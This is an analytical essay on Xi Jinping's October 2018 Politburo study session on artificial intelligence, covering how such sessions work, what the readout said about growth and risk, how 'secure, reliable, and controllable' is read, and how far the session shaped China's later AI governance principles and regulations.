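# Xi Jinping's October 2018 Politburo study session on artificial intelligence

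## What was the session, and why did the Politburo study AI in 2018?

On the afternoon of 31 October 2018 the Politburo, the leading body of the Chinese Communist Party, held a study session on artificial intelligence (AI). The Politburo had 25 members at the time, and Xi Jinping headed it as the party's general secretary. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured on the state and direction of the field, the members discussed the subject, and Xi gave a speech. Xi mainly argued that China had to develop AI faster to gain the initiative in global competition over science and technology. He wanted this development to be "healthy", an official term for growth on a sound and orderly course. Much more briefly, he asked for attention to the risks of AI and to the law and ethics around it.

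Most of what outsiders know about that afternoon's closed meeting comes from the official summary, or readout, that the state news agency Xinhua published the same day. The readout has one sentence on Gao's lecture and one on the discussion, and the rest covers Xi's remarks. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) made it available in English within a week. DigiChina, then a project of the American think tank New America, translates Chinese documents on digital policy.

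### How a study session works

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, began the collective study sessions soon after he became general secretary in 2002. The first, on 26 December 2002, covered the constitution. Hart (2021), in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, counted 151 sessions by summer 2021, about eight a year, most of them held on the same day as the Politburo's monthly meeting. The AI session was the ninth for the Politburo that took office in October 2017.

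*The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (Yiyi Lu, 2007) gives the fullest early account of the preparations. The party's Central Policy Research Office chose a topic and handed it to the relevant ministry, which assembled a team of researchers and picked the lecturers. The General Office, which runs the Central Committee's business, had to approve the lecturers, and both offices checked the final text. A team usually had three months. Officials then attended two or three full rehearsals and corrected the speakers' volume, tone and pace. At the session, two experts spoke for 40 minutes each, the members had half an hour for questions and discussion, and Hu Jintao summed up in ten minutes.

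Xi kept this format but made some changes, which Gore's *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020) describes. He cut the lecturers from two to one and brought in many more officials to speak about their own departments. All the lecturers in Hu's first term were scholars, but 35 of those in Xi's first term were not. Gao, a working academic, fit the older pattern. Xi also talks for longer. Gore estimates that Xi's speech at his first session, in November 2012, would have taken 45 to 50 minutes to read aloud. Politburo members can propose topics from their own policy areas, and so can party offices and policy commissions. Gore and Hart both think Xi makes the final choice, though each infers this from how the system works.

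Lu listed several purposes for the sessions besides hearing an expert. The leaders use them to signal their priorities to lower officials, promote new programmes, reach agreement among themselves and get existing decisions carried out. They also use them to spot talented academics, mark anniversaries and build an image as studious, modern rulers. Staff of the General Office told Chinese reporters that the sessions mattered far more for carrying out policy than for informing it. Lu found this believable because the sessions are so heavily rehearsed, and a leader who simply wants advice can call in an expert at any time.

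Many analysts therefore think the leadership uses a session to settle and announce a policy line, and seldom to work one out. An anonymous writer in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argued in 2025 that sessions typically "solidify and broadcast" the leader's views. Gore, more harshly, thinks the sessions under Xi have drifted towards "political charade". The Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) takes a kinder view, describing the sessions as a way for the Politburo to gather input and refine its thinking as well as to align the party.

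There is some evidence for the kinder view. Zhang Li, an education ministry researcher who lectured in August 2006, told Xinhua that the members had a heated discussion about rural schools, and that the government afterwards raised its subsidies for poor rural students. But this is a lecturer's account of his own influence, and it dates from Hu's time. Under Xi, the effects of the general secretary's speech are easier to trace. Senior ministry officials study the speech and sometimes cite it. Hart gives the example of two government bodies whose 2021 guidance on blockchain referred to Xi's speech at a 2019 study session.

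### The plan that came first

The government had already settled its AI policy. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), which set goals for three dates. The figures below come from DigiChina's full translation, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’ (2017)* (2017).

| Target date | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law, ethics and safety |
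|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; a world lead in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI security |
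| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, ethical norms and policies |

The last column matters more than the 2030 goal, the focus of foreign coverage, for judging what Xi said about risk. It shows that the government had taken on responsibilities in law, ethics and safety fifteen months before he spoke. The Plan predicted that AI would change the structure of employment, intrude on privacy, unsettle legal concepts and cause trouble in international relations. It called for AI's development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable".

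The plan also called for research into who bears civil and criminal responsibility when an AI system is involved, and how to trace a decision back to someone accountable for it. This research was to start with self-driving cars and service robots, which were closest to wide use. The plan proposed a code of conduct for designers of AI products. Its security measures included early warning, methods for testing systems, and supervision from the design of an algorithm to its use. Supervisors were to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

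The passage on law opens with a call for research on legal, ethical and social issues and for rules that ensure healthy development. Xi repeated this call almost word for word in 2018. The State Council put the passage under a heading about laws and norms "that promote the development of AI", in a chapter that also offers tax breaks for AI companies and training for workers. It took the risks seriously enough to assign work on them, but it presented regulation as one way to support a growing industry.

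They also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. According to Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, the State Council set up an office under the Ministry of Science and Technology in September 2017 to carry out the Plan, with 15 other agencies taking part. Cities and provinces wrote their own plans. Triolo and Goodrich doubted that these efforts would last. Earlier national drives, for the "internet of things" in 2008 and for big data in 2013, had appeared to fade in the bureaucracy, and private companies were already well ahead of the government.

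A study session is one way for the leadership to keep such a drive from fading, and Xi had already used one for a related subject, big data, on 8 December 2017. The computer scientist Mei Hong lectured, and Xi called on government agencies and industries to share more of their data. Large data sets can be critical for building AI systems, and Triolo and Goodrich thought it likely that the leadership had made its older data strategy part of the new push for AI. The AI session followed less than eleven months later, and the Politburo went on to study blockchain in 2019 and quantum technology in 2020. Under Xi it studied particular technologies one at a time, whereas under Hu, as Hart points out, it had studied science policy in broad terms.

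The ChinaTalk writer presumes that the 2018 session served to clarify how officials should interpret and carry out the 2017 Plan. This is a good guess because it fits both what the General Office's staff told reporters about the purpose of study sessions and the overlap in wording between the Plan and Xi's speech.

### The autumn of 2018

Six weeks before the session, Xi discussed AI publicly in a letter to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which opened in Shanghai on 17 September. According to the text in China Daily's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018), he wrote that AI was raising new questions in law, security, employment, ethics and government, and that countries needed to work on them together. He offered to share technology, data and markets. The audience explains much of this emphasis on cooperation. Xinhua's readout of the Politburo session contains much about competition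 between countries and nothing about cooperation.

The members also had competition in mind because of the economy, which the Politburo had met to discuss earlier on 31 October. Gitter, Bowie and Callan (2018), in *Weekly Report 2|4 10.27.2018-11.2.2018*, quote the official account, in which the leaders called the economy steady overall but admitted to growing "downward pressure", difficulties in some industries and profound changes in the external environment. These external changes included the trade war with the United States. SCMP's *Develop and control*, a news story in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, linked the two meetings, reporting that the Politburo first looked for ways to handle the damage it expected from the trade war, then turned to AI. American and European officials had complained repeatedly about Chinese industrial policy, above all "Made in China 2025", a state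 plan for advanced manufacturing in which AI was important. The day after the session, Xi discussed trade with President Donald Trump by telephone and assured a meeting of Chinese entrepreneurs that the party still supported private business.

The Politburo may have studied AI on the same day it discussed the economy only because study sessions normally fall on the day of a Politburo meeting. If Gao had the usual three months to prepare, the party had settled on AI by about the end of July, before anyone had the autumn's economic figures. The trade dispute is a more likely cause, since it was already under way by then and had exposed how far Chinese companies depended on American parts. The economic trouble probably did affect what the leaders emphasized. At both meetings they talked of an economy moving from fast growth to "high-quality" growth, and Xi presented AI as one of the things that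 would drive it.

### The lecturer, and what the leaders were hearing

Gao Wen worked on visual processing and facial recognition. He held a chair at Peking University, belonged to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and was a deputy director of the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research. He also sat on the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee, which the State Council had called for in the 2017 Plan to advise on major decisions about AI. The science ministry announced the committee in November 2017. Triolo and Goodrich list 27 members, mostly senior scientists, with some specialists in military technology and executives from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and other companies. The members included Mei Hong, the lecturer on big data, and Zheng Nanning, who would lecture when the Politburo next studied AI, in 2025. The Politburo therefore learned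 about AI from one of the Plan's official advisers, who was unlikely to question its direction.

The party has not published Gao's lecture. Xinhua reported only that he explained the issue and offered opinions and suggestions. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper titled "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence means AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The ChinaTalk writer cites the paper as a sign that Xi picks experts who worry about AI's dangers. The paper is weak evidence about 2018, because it came out three years after the lecture and the field had changed a great deal by then. The same writer also argues that the party chooses lecturers to deliver what Xi already expects to hear.

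A better guide is a lecture on AI that Tan Tieniu gave that same autumn to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent core of China's legislature. Tan was deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and, like Gao, a specialist in computer vision. DigiChina published a translation in November in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). Because he was speaking to lawmakers, Tan may have dwelt on legal questions more than Gao did. Otherwise, the two men had much the same task of explaining the same technology and national plan to senior politicians, and they spoke within weeks of each other.

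Tan said bluntly that China was behind the United States. China published more AI papers than any other country but ranked 34th in how often they were cited. In his own count of high-quality papers on leading topics, the United States had 1,325 and China 248. American companies were ahead in chips, operating systems and open-source software, and a 2018 ranking of AI chip companies had no Chinese firm in its top ten. He said the recent American ban on selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, showed that China had to build its own core components, advanced chips and basic software to avoid a repeat. He also warned of a bubble, complaining that after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, local governments and investors had rushed into AI with little idea of what it could do.

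He was cautious about the technology itself, saying that programs could beat people at narrow tasks such as recognising faces but that general AI was still at its starting stage. The social problems he described were therefore immediate: loss of privacy, biased systems, traffic rules for driverless cars, the ownership of works that AI creates, and whether a machine could have legal standing. He also mentioned larger fears, citing a report by researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions on malicious uses of AI, and naming loss of control over security as a possible harm. But he listed the idea that robots would rule the world within 30 years as a popular misconception, and thought such misconceptions would hold back the development of AI. He told the legislators that China's laws and risk management were lagging, and argued for catching up because the lag could become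 a major constraint on the industry's next stage of growth.

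## What did Xi say, and what did he mean by "secure, reliable, and controllable"?

Xi, like Tan, treated law and ethics mainly as things a growing AI industry would need. The readout runs to about 1,100 words in DigiChina's translation, and most of it is instructions about what China "must" do. Xinhua's editors chose what to include, so Xi may have spent more or less time on a subject than the readout suggests.

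### The speech in order

Xi began by calling AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect. The lead goose flies at the front and shields the rest of the flock from the wind. A later article in Chinese state media, Huanqiu's *人工智能的“头雁”效应*, applies the image to AI's effect on manufacturing, farming, medicine and education. Xi then listed the technologies behind AI's rapid progress, such as big data and supercomputing, and its new characteristics, including deep learning, cooperation between people and machines, and "autonomous operation". In Chinese, this list is almost word for word the same as one in the opening of the 2017 Plan, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017). Autonomy appears in it as a sign of progress, with no suggestion that it might be a problem. Xi said faster development would help China "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition".

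The longest part of the readout, about 300 words, concerns research and technology. Xi wanted more work on basic theory and told the party to support scientists who ventured into the "no man's land" at the frontier of the field. He returned several times to "critical and core technologies", such as advanced chips, which China's leaders do not want to depend on foreign suppliers for. He said China had to study its weak points and make sure these technologies were "firmly grasped in our own hands". He counted the country's huge quantities of data and its large market as advantages, and asked for more training of specialists.

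He next said that AI should help drive the economy's shift to "high-quality" growth. He wanted AI used in farming, manufacturing and services, and expected new sources of growth in areas from low-carbon industry to supply chains. He also wanted companies strong enough to help others develop, and "intelligent" infrastructure. The readout does not mention workers whom automation might displace, although Xi had raised employment in his Shanghai letter.

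The last long paragraph starts with daily life, where Xi called for AI in education, medicine, sports, housing, transport, care for disabled and elderly people, and domestic service. He then turned to government, calling for AI systems for public services and official decisions, shared government data, better predictions of what the public needs, and "smart cities", which use sensors and data to run urban services. He also asked for the "deep application of AI in the field of public security" and for its use in protecting the environment.

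He turned to risk only after this, in two sentences. He asked officials to analyse and prevent the potential risks of AI's development, protect the people's interests and national security, and "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable". He also asked for research across disciplines on legal, ethical and social issues, and for laws, institutions and ethical principles to ensure AI's healthy development. The readout ends with an instruction to leading officials to study the technology, coordinate their work and increase policy support.

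### How little the risk passage contains

The two sentences take up about 75 words of the translation, or one word in fifteen. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a 2025 set of expert comments, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, point out that documents of this rank often give safety only a sentence or two. The passage's length therefore shows that risk was not what the party most wanted officials to take from the session, but not that Xi was indifferent to it.

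Xi named no agency to do the work and set no deadline. These omissions mean little, because the readout gives none for chips or training either, and the 2017 Plan had already assigned many of the tasks. International cooperation, a theme of the Shanghai letter, is also missing.

The absence of any named hazard is more telling, because the 2017 Plan and Tan's lecture had both named several. Xinhua mentioned sports and domestic service among the uses of AI but gave no example of a danger. An official who wanted to know which risks to analyse would have had to go back to the Plan.

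### What reached readers of English

China's official English-language media gave a shorter account, and whether it included risk depended on the outlet. Xinhua's English report, which the Chinese news site 东北网 carried as *Xi stresses boosting healthy development of new-generation AI* (2018), kept most of the passage. It includes the call for risk analysis, the protection of the people's interests and national security, and the need for laws and ethics. It translates the three adjectives as "safe, reliable and controllable". It omits the request for research on legal, ethical and social issues, the "lead goose" metaphor, the line about global competition, and the uses of AI in government and public security.

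These cuts gave risk and regulation more weight. They take up about 56 of the roughly 390 words in Xinhua's English report, or one word in seven, which is about twice their share of the Chinese readout. The English version also seems milder because it leaves out competition with other countries and how AI could help the police. The editors may have had foreign readers in mind, but they may equally have been cutting for length. They did keep Xi's demand that core technologies stay in China's hands, which foreign critics of Chinese industrial policy were unlikely to welcome.

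Two other state outlets omitted the risk passage. *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (Cao, 2018), a China Daily article published the next morning, covered growth, core technologies and the training of specialists. Its closest reference to risk was the phrase "healthy development", which a foreign reader would be unlikely to take as a warning. *President Xi demands 'all-round efforts' for improving AI innovation capability* (2018), from the state's international broadcaster CGTN, left out even that phrase, but reported the aim of winning the initiative in global competition. Until DigiChina published its translation on 5 November, someone following the session in English through either outlet could have missed that Xi had mentioned risk.

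### Whether a fuller text exists

The party has since republished the speech, but apparently at no greater length. In May 2023 it published *论科技自立自强*, a collection of 50 texts by Xi from 2013 to 2022 on self-reliance in science and technology. Some of them had never been published before, according to Xinhua's *Book of Xi's discourses on sci-tech self-reliance published* (2023). The book includes the AI speech, which could have been one of the unpublished texts.

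The AI text in the volume is probably the readout that Xinhua published on 31 October 2018, or something very like it. Xinhua's official guide to the volume, printed in Chongqing Daily (2023), calls the text the "main points" (要点) of Xi's speech, as it does for his speeches at the sessions on big data and quantum technology. It calls the texts from the sessions on intellectual property in 2020 and the digital economy in 2021 the "main part" (主要部分) of the speech, which implies something closer to what he actually said. A college of Sichuan University reprinted the guide for party members in *党支部学习参考资料*, and in that copy the web link for the AI speech leads to a page with the same date as the readout.

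*习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略* (Yang, 2024) discusses Xi's thinking on AI at length in a leading Chinese journal of Marxism. Yang, a professor at Shanghai University, quotes the 2018 speech repeatedly, citing the People's Daily report of 1 November 2018 each time. This also suggests that no fuller version was available, since a specialist writing on this subject would probably have used it.

The guide's few-sentence summary of the AI speech covers competition, core technologies, industry and daily life, but not risk. Space was short, but the editors did include a clause on protecting national data in their summary of the big data speech. Five years on, the people who compile Xi's works still did not count the risk passage among his main points about AI.

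### Safe or secure

DigiChina's translation uses "secure" for *anquan* (安全), which can mean either safety or security. English speakers usually distinguish a safe machine, which does not hurt people by accident, from a secure one, which resists attack. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains that in Chinese discussions of AI the word can refer to the extreme dangers that Western researchers call AI safety, to the protection of AI models against hackers, or to the control of politically sensitive content. DigiChina has translated it both ways, as "safe" in the 2017 Plan and as "secure" in Xi's speech a year later, and its editor has since noted that English terms for the word are "rarely perfect".

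Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the leaders who used the phrase over the years meant something closer to "secure". He reads the context as suggesting that they were concerned with national security and sovereign control over AI, not with whether the systems were technically safe. Wagner and Zhou use the word "safe" and treat the 2018 session as an early example of Chinese leaders talking about AI safety. Both readings served larger arguments. Sheehan was describing how Chinese views had changed since about 2020, which makes the earlier years look like a time before real concern about safety. Wagner and Zhou wanted to show that the message of 2025 had precedents.

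The Chinese wording gives Sheehan some support. *Anquan* appears three times within a few lines. Xi first recommended AI for "public security" (公共安全), then asked officials to protect "national security" (国家安全), and then said that AI itself had to be *anquan*. The first two uses concern public order and the state, and a Chinese official would naturally hear the third in the same way. DigiChina's "secure" keeps this repetition in English, which Xinhua lost by switching from "national security" to "safe".

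Xi has also used the same vocabulary to describe China's ability to manage without foreign suppliers. In an April 2020 speech, he asked for domestic supply chains that were "independent and controllable, secure and reliable" (自主可控、安全可靠) in fields that matter to national security, so that the economy could keep running even in extreme circumstances. The speech appears in a collection of his remarks on science published by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS).

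In the 2018 sentence, however, the three adjectives are harder to read as a concern about foreign dependence. Xi left out "independent" (自主), the word that normally marks that concern, and he had already discussed dependence at length when he talked about core technologies. The risk sentence begins with the potential risks of developing AI, whereas the danger with foreign chips is that China might be unable to develop it. Xi also applied "reliable" to AI itself, and reliability is a quality of a working system. The 2017 Plan used the same three adjectives just after a list of risks that did not include dependence on foreign suppliers.

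Xi also combined the two concerns in a speech to provincial and ministerial leaders about preventing major risks on 21 January 2019, less than three months after the session. According to the text in the CAS collection, he asked them to close gaps in China's technology and build up national laboratories. He then called for an early-warning system for "science and technology security" (科技安全) and faster legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, drones and service robots. Some of these technologies, such as self-driving cars, can injure people wherever their chips are made. For Xi, then, *anquan* covered both the strength of the country's technology and the harm that technology might do to people.

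The 2018 sentence probably has the same breadth. Sheehan is right about the emphasis, because Xi mentioned national security in the sentence and said nothing technical about how AI systems fail. But Sheehan contrasts sovereign control with technical safety too sharply, since Xi also called for reliable systems. Wagner and Zhou are right that the concern with safety goes back to 2018, as long as "safety" has its ordinary meaning. Many Western researchers now use the word to mean keeping a highly capable AI from escaping human control. Nothing in the readout suggests that Xi was worried about that, though "controllable" could easily give a reader today that impression. Xi did not say who would control AI systems, and in 2018 the obvious candidates were the companies that made them and the officials who supervised them.

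Yang's article treats the two sentences as Xi's "view on ethical norms", one of four parts of his thinking on AI. The dangers Yang lists include breaches of privacy, the manipulation of algorithms by "hostile forces", and the spread of ideas such as neoliberalism and "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of history that undermine it. Yang wrote six years after the speech and in the party's own terms, so the article is poor evidence of what Xi had in mind. It does show that the wording could be read to include political control of content, which neither "safe" nor "secure" would suggest to most English speakers.

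### An early American reading

Gregory Allen, one of the first American analysts to use the speech, paid no attention to this phrase. After four trips to China in the second half of 2018, he wrote *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He concluded from the Politburo session that China's leaders wanted both to lead the world in AI and to depend less on foreign technology, citing Xi's remarks about marching "in the front ranks" of AI theory and keeping core technologies in China's own hands.

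This is a fair account of most of the readout. But Allen's quotations match DigiChina's translation almost exactly, so he had very probably seen the two sentences on risk that he left out. Elsewhere in the report he describes Chinese worries about AI in some detail, using sources other than Xi. Fu Ying, a senior legislator on foreign affairs, had said in July 2018 that countries should cooperate to prevent the threat of AI, and a government think tank had warned against an arms race. One official told Allen privately that AI weapons might make states more willing to attack each other.

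These were mostly worries about war and relations between states. Allen did not mention that Xi had also talked about the people's interests and about laws and ethics for AI at home. Allen also left out what Xi said about public security, even though he wrote about surveillance in Xinjiang and quoted a People's Armed Police general who credited a "smart city system" with helping to track terrorists there. Xi had asked for more smart cities and more AI in public security in the sentence just before he turned to risk.

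## Did the session change Chinese AI policy?

Allen used the speech as evidence of what China's leaders wanted. Its effect on what officials did is harder to establish, because the State Council had already given them most of the same instructions in the 2017 Plan. The session probably added some authority to the Plan and supplied a few phrases for later documents. It seems to have had little to do with the binding rules that China began writing in 2021.

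The best evidence of influence would be a later policy document that cites the session. Repeated wording is weaker evidence, and counts only if the wording first appeared in Xinhua's readout, since officials could otherwise have taken it from the Plan. Timing is weaker still, because Chinese ministries and cities issued AI policies throughout these years, and many would have come out after October 2018 even without the session.

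The 2021 guidance that Hart mentioned cites the Politburo's 2019 session on blockchain. ChinaTalk attributes this guidance to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which also writes AI policy, so it is reasonable to look for citations of the 2018 session in the ministry's AI documents.

### What officials cited

No known ministry or local document from 2018 to 2021 names the AI session. One may well exist among the many AI policies of those years, but several of the most likely candidates do not mention the session.

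The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a work plan in November 2018, weeks after Xi spoke, inviting companies to compete for state support in developing AI products. *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation in the New Generation*, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, covers 16 fields, from vehicles and drones to medical devices and chips, with goals for 2020. In self-driving cars, the ministry wanted Chinese chips to narrow the gap with the best in the world. Xi had just demanded this sort of work on core technologies, but the opening of the Chinese text lists only the 2017 Plan and a three-year action plan as the programme's basis. The ministry had probably done most of the drafting before the session.

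The city of Beijing announced its own AI plan and set up a research institute on 14 November 2018, two weeks after the session. That is very little time to write a plan and found an institute. Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) lists breakthroughs in AI "theories, methods, tools and systems" among the plan's aims. That phrase is in both the session's readout and the earlier 2017 Plan.

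By the following summer, officials had started to cite Xi on AI without identifying the source. Shanghai's July 2019 plan for an AI district at Maqiao opens with his "important instructions" on speeding up the development of new-generation AI. In August 2019 the science ministry referred to his important instructions on AI, and in June 2020 Chongqing's government referred to a series of them. These instructions could include the Politburo speech, Xi's letter to the Shanghai conference, or comments that the party never published. Shanghai's phrase is close to the main message of the Politburo session's readout, but the city's officials may have been referring to the letter.

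The science ministry's document matters most of the three because it set the rules for a national programme. CSET's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* describes a plan to turn about 20 cities into pilot zones for AI by 2023. The cities would test policies in areas such as open data and intellectual property, and run long-term "social experiments" to record how AI affected jobs and incomes. The ministry's list of uses for AI ends with care for elderly and disabled people and housekeeping, as Xi's list did. The similarity may come from the speech, although both items are common in lists of public services. If the session shaped any policy of 2019, it was most likely this programme.

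But opening lines of this kind are partly a formality. MIIT's notice for a similar AI product competition in 2025, *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), began with Xi's instructions on AI, whereas the 2018 version had begun with the Plan. Citing Xi shows that officials wanted to be seen following him, but not that they would have acted differently without him.

The difference between AI and blockchain probably arose because officials working on AI could cite the 2017 Plan, which was far more detailed than Xi's speech. Xi's speech on blockchain may have been the most authoritative statement available on that subject.

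State media still cite the AI session by name. In August 2025 the state broadcaster published an article on the "lead goose" effect, also carried by Huanqiu, that opens with Xi's metaphor and the date of the session. It then describes a steelworks in Liaoning where digital technology had raised labour productivity by 65 percent. Its section on the history of policy covers the 2017 Plan, the national five-year plan and a 2024 party meeting, but not the session.

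### The words of the 2019 Governance Principles

The science ministry set up an expert committee on AI governance in February 2019, less than four months after the session. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) reports that the committee was meant to address the legal and ethical issues around AI, which is close to what Xi had requested. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, headed the committee.

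On 17 June 2019 the committee issued eight Governance Principles. It called for AI to be fair, inclusive, secure and controllable, to respect privacy, and to be in harmony with human values. It also called for shared responsibility, open collaboration and "agile governance", which means adjusting the rules as the technology and its risks develop. Unlike Xi, the committee named specific dangers, including bias in data and algorithms, the theft of personal information, and monopolies over data. It also wanted research on the risks of "increasingly advanced AI".

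In DigiChina's translation, the introduction to the Principles sounds much like Xi's remarks in the readout. The committee wrote of promoting the "healthy development" of new-generation AI and ensuring that it is "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". This similarity alone doesn't show that the committee was carrying out Xi's speech, so the table also compares the wording with the 2017 Plan and with a draft pledge that an industry body had written a month earlier.

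| Wording | 2017 Plan | Readout, October 2018 | Draft pledge, May 2019 | Principles, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is profoundly changing human society and the world | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| New features such as human-machine cooperation and group intelligence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Healthy development" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Secure, reliable and controllable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
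| AI as an "important driving force" of a new technological revolution | Looser version | Yes | Yes | No |

Every phrase that the Principles share with the readout was already in the Plan, so the match cannot show that the session shaped the Principles. In the first row, the committee's statement that AI is changing human society and the world is closer to the Plan's first sentence than to anything in Xinhua's readout. The drafters almost certainly worked from the Plan, whether or not they also used the speech.

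The ministry's own explanation supports this. Deputy science minister Li Meng spoke at an AI conference in Beijing on 31 October 2019, exactly a year after the session. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) reported that Li listed the committee, the Principles and the pilot zones among the ministry's steps to carry out the 2017 Plan.

Xi's speech may still have led the ministry to act sooner. The ministry set up the committee 19 months after the State Council issued the Plan but within four months of the session. But the Plan's 2020 deadline for ethical norms meant that someone had to start writing them by 2019 anyway.

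The draft pledge is more likely to have borrowed from the session. It came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body of companies, universities and research institutes set up in 2017 at the prompting of several ministries. In DigiChina's translations, the pledge begins by calling AI an "important driving force for a new round of scientific and technological revolution", the same words appear near the top of the readout, and the rest of the clause matches too. The pledge also promises "more intelligent modes of working and lifestyles", where Xi had spoken of "more intelligent work styles and lifestyles".

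Part of this match is stock language. Xi had used the phrase "new round of scientific and technological revolution and industrial transformation" at another study session in 2013. Describing AI as an important driving force of that revolution is more distinctive, but the alliance could have found that description in another speech or article published after the Plan. The alliance probably took the sentence from the readout or from something that quoted it.

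Even so, the alliance borrowed a sentence about the importance of AI. Its more substantial commitments have no counterpart in the readout. Members would promise to ensure that people could supervise an AI system and quickly take it over, to look for new kinds of insurance against harm from AI, and to help retrain workers who lost their jobs to AI.

### Where the binding rules came from

Xi had also asked for laws and regulations, and within five years China had some of the world's first binding national rules on AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, led the work on all of them.

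Regulation began with recommendation algorithms, which choose the news, videos and products that each user sees. Rules signed on 31 December 2021 let users switch these algorithms off and require companies to intervene by hand so that lists of trending topics conform to "mainstream value orientations". Companies may not use a customer's characteristics to set unreasonably different prices, and they must protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm decides. The regulator also created a registry where companies file information about any algorithm that could influence public opinion.

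Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in November 2022. The term covers deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or audio made with AI, and most other content that AI generates or alters. Providers must add a digital watermark to this content, and a visible label if it could mislead the public. ChatGPT came out five days after the regulator finished these rules, and by April 2023 the regulator had drafted a third set, for generative AI such as chatbots. The draft required both the training data and the output to be true and accurate, which was practically impossible to achieve. After scholars objected and companies such as Baidu lobbied against it, the government published a much milder version in July.

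In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) argues that the party's top leaders did not create these rules by edict. He traces the terms and requirements of the first two regulations back through the press, technical committees and academic debate. He follows the rules on recommendation algorithms back to events well before the Politburo session. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, founder of the technology company ByteDance, told a business magazine that his popular news app Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. This worried the party, which had always been able to hold a person responsible for giving a story prominence. The party newspaper People's Daily soon published a rebuttal, and in September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. In April 2018, six months before the session, the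 regulator ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

Deepfakes became a public issue in China only after the session, but for unrelated reasons. In February 2019 an internet user put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a 1994 television series. The clip spread quickly, and its maker took it down within two days and apologised. By April a legislative committee had proposed a ban on faking a person's likeness with information technology. The protections for workers came from a public outcry over a 2020 magazine article, which drew on research by Chinese sociologists to describe how food delivery companies' algorithms endangered couriers. Regulators added the protections within a year.

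The regulator began preparing more general rules soon after the session. In early 2019 it asked the industry alliance that had drafted the pledge to form a committee on AI and online content, and the committee chose recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as two of its three subjects. Xi's speech may have encouraged this, but the readout mentions neither technology. According to Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), the party first called specifically for measures on both in a December 2020 document about the rule of law. That document was a much clearer party mandate for the algorithm rules than Xi's speech.

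Sheehan's method is better at finding public influences, such as a newspaper campaign, than private ones, such as an instruction from Xi's office, which might leave no public record. He still thinks that Xi sets the general direction and has the last word on decisions. The 2018 speech could have helped indirectly, by making it safer for officials to propose limits on an industry that the state was promoting. But the early rules are mainly about controlling what people see online, and Xi's 2016 demand that official media serve the party is closer to that concern than anything he said about AI in the readout.

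### Growth, control and the general AI law

The session does not stand out as a turning point in Chinese AI policy. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that the leadership promotes growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens control when it feels strong, and divides the years since 2017 into four periods. The session fell in the first, which lasted until early 2020 and combined heavy investment with little regulation. The government then cracked down on technology companies, when China led the world in facial recognition and its economy was recovering quickly from the pandemic. The government became more lenient in late 2022, after ChatGPT had shown how far behind Chinese companies were and while growth was slumping. The fourth period began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to the best American ones,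 although the economy was still weak.

Xi spoke in the middle of the first period, so on this account policy was much the same before and after his speech. Periods this broad could hide a small effect. The first was also not quite as permissive as Singer and Sheehan suggest, since the regulator acted against Toutiao during it. Still, their argument helps explain why Xi's request for laws produced so little at first. In 2018 the leaders thought China was behind and wanted its companies to catch up. The government wrote binding rules once it believed the industry could handle them, and softened the next set when it was less sure.

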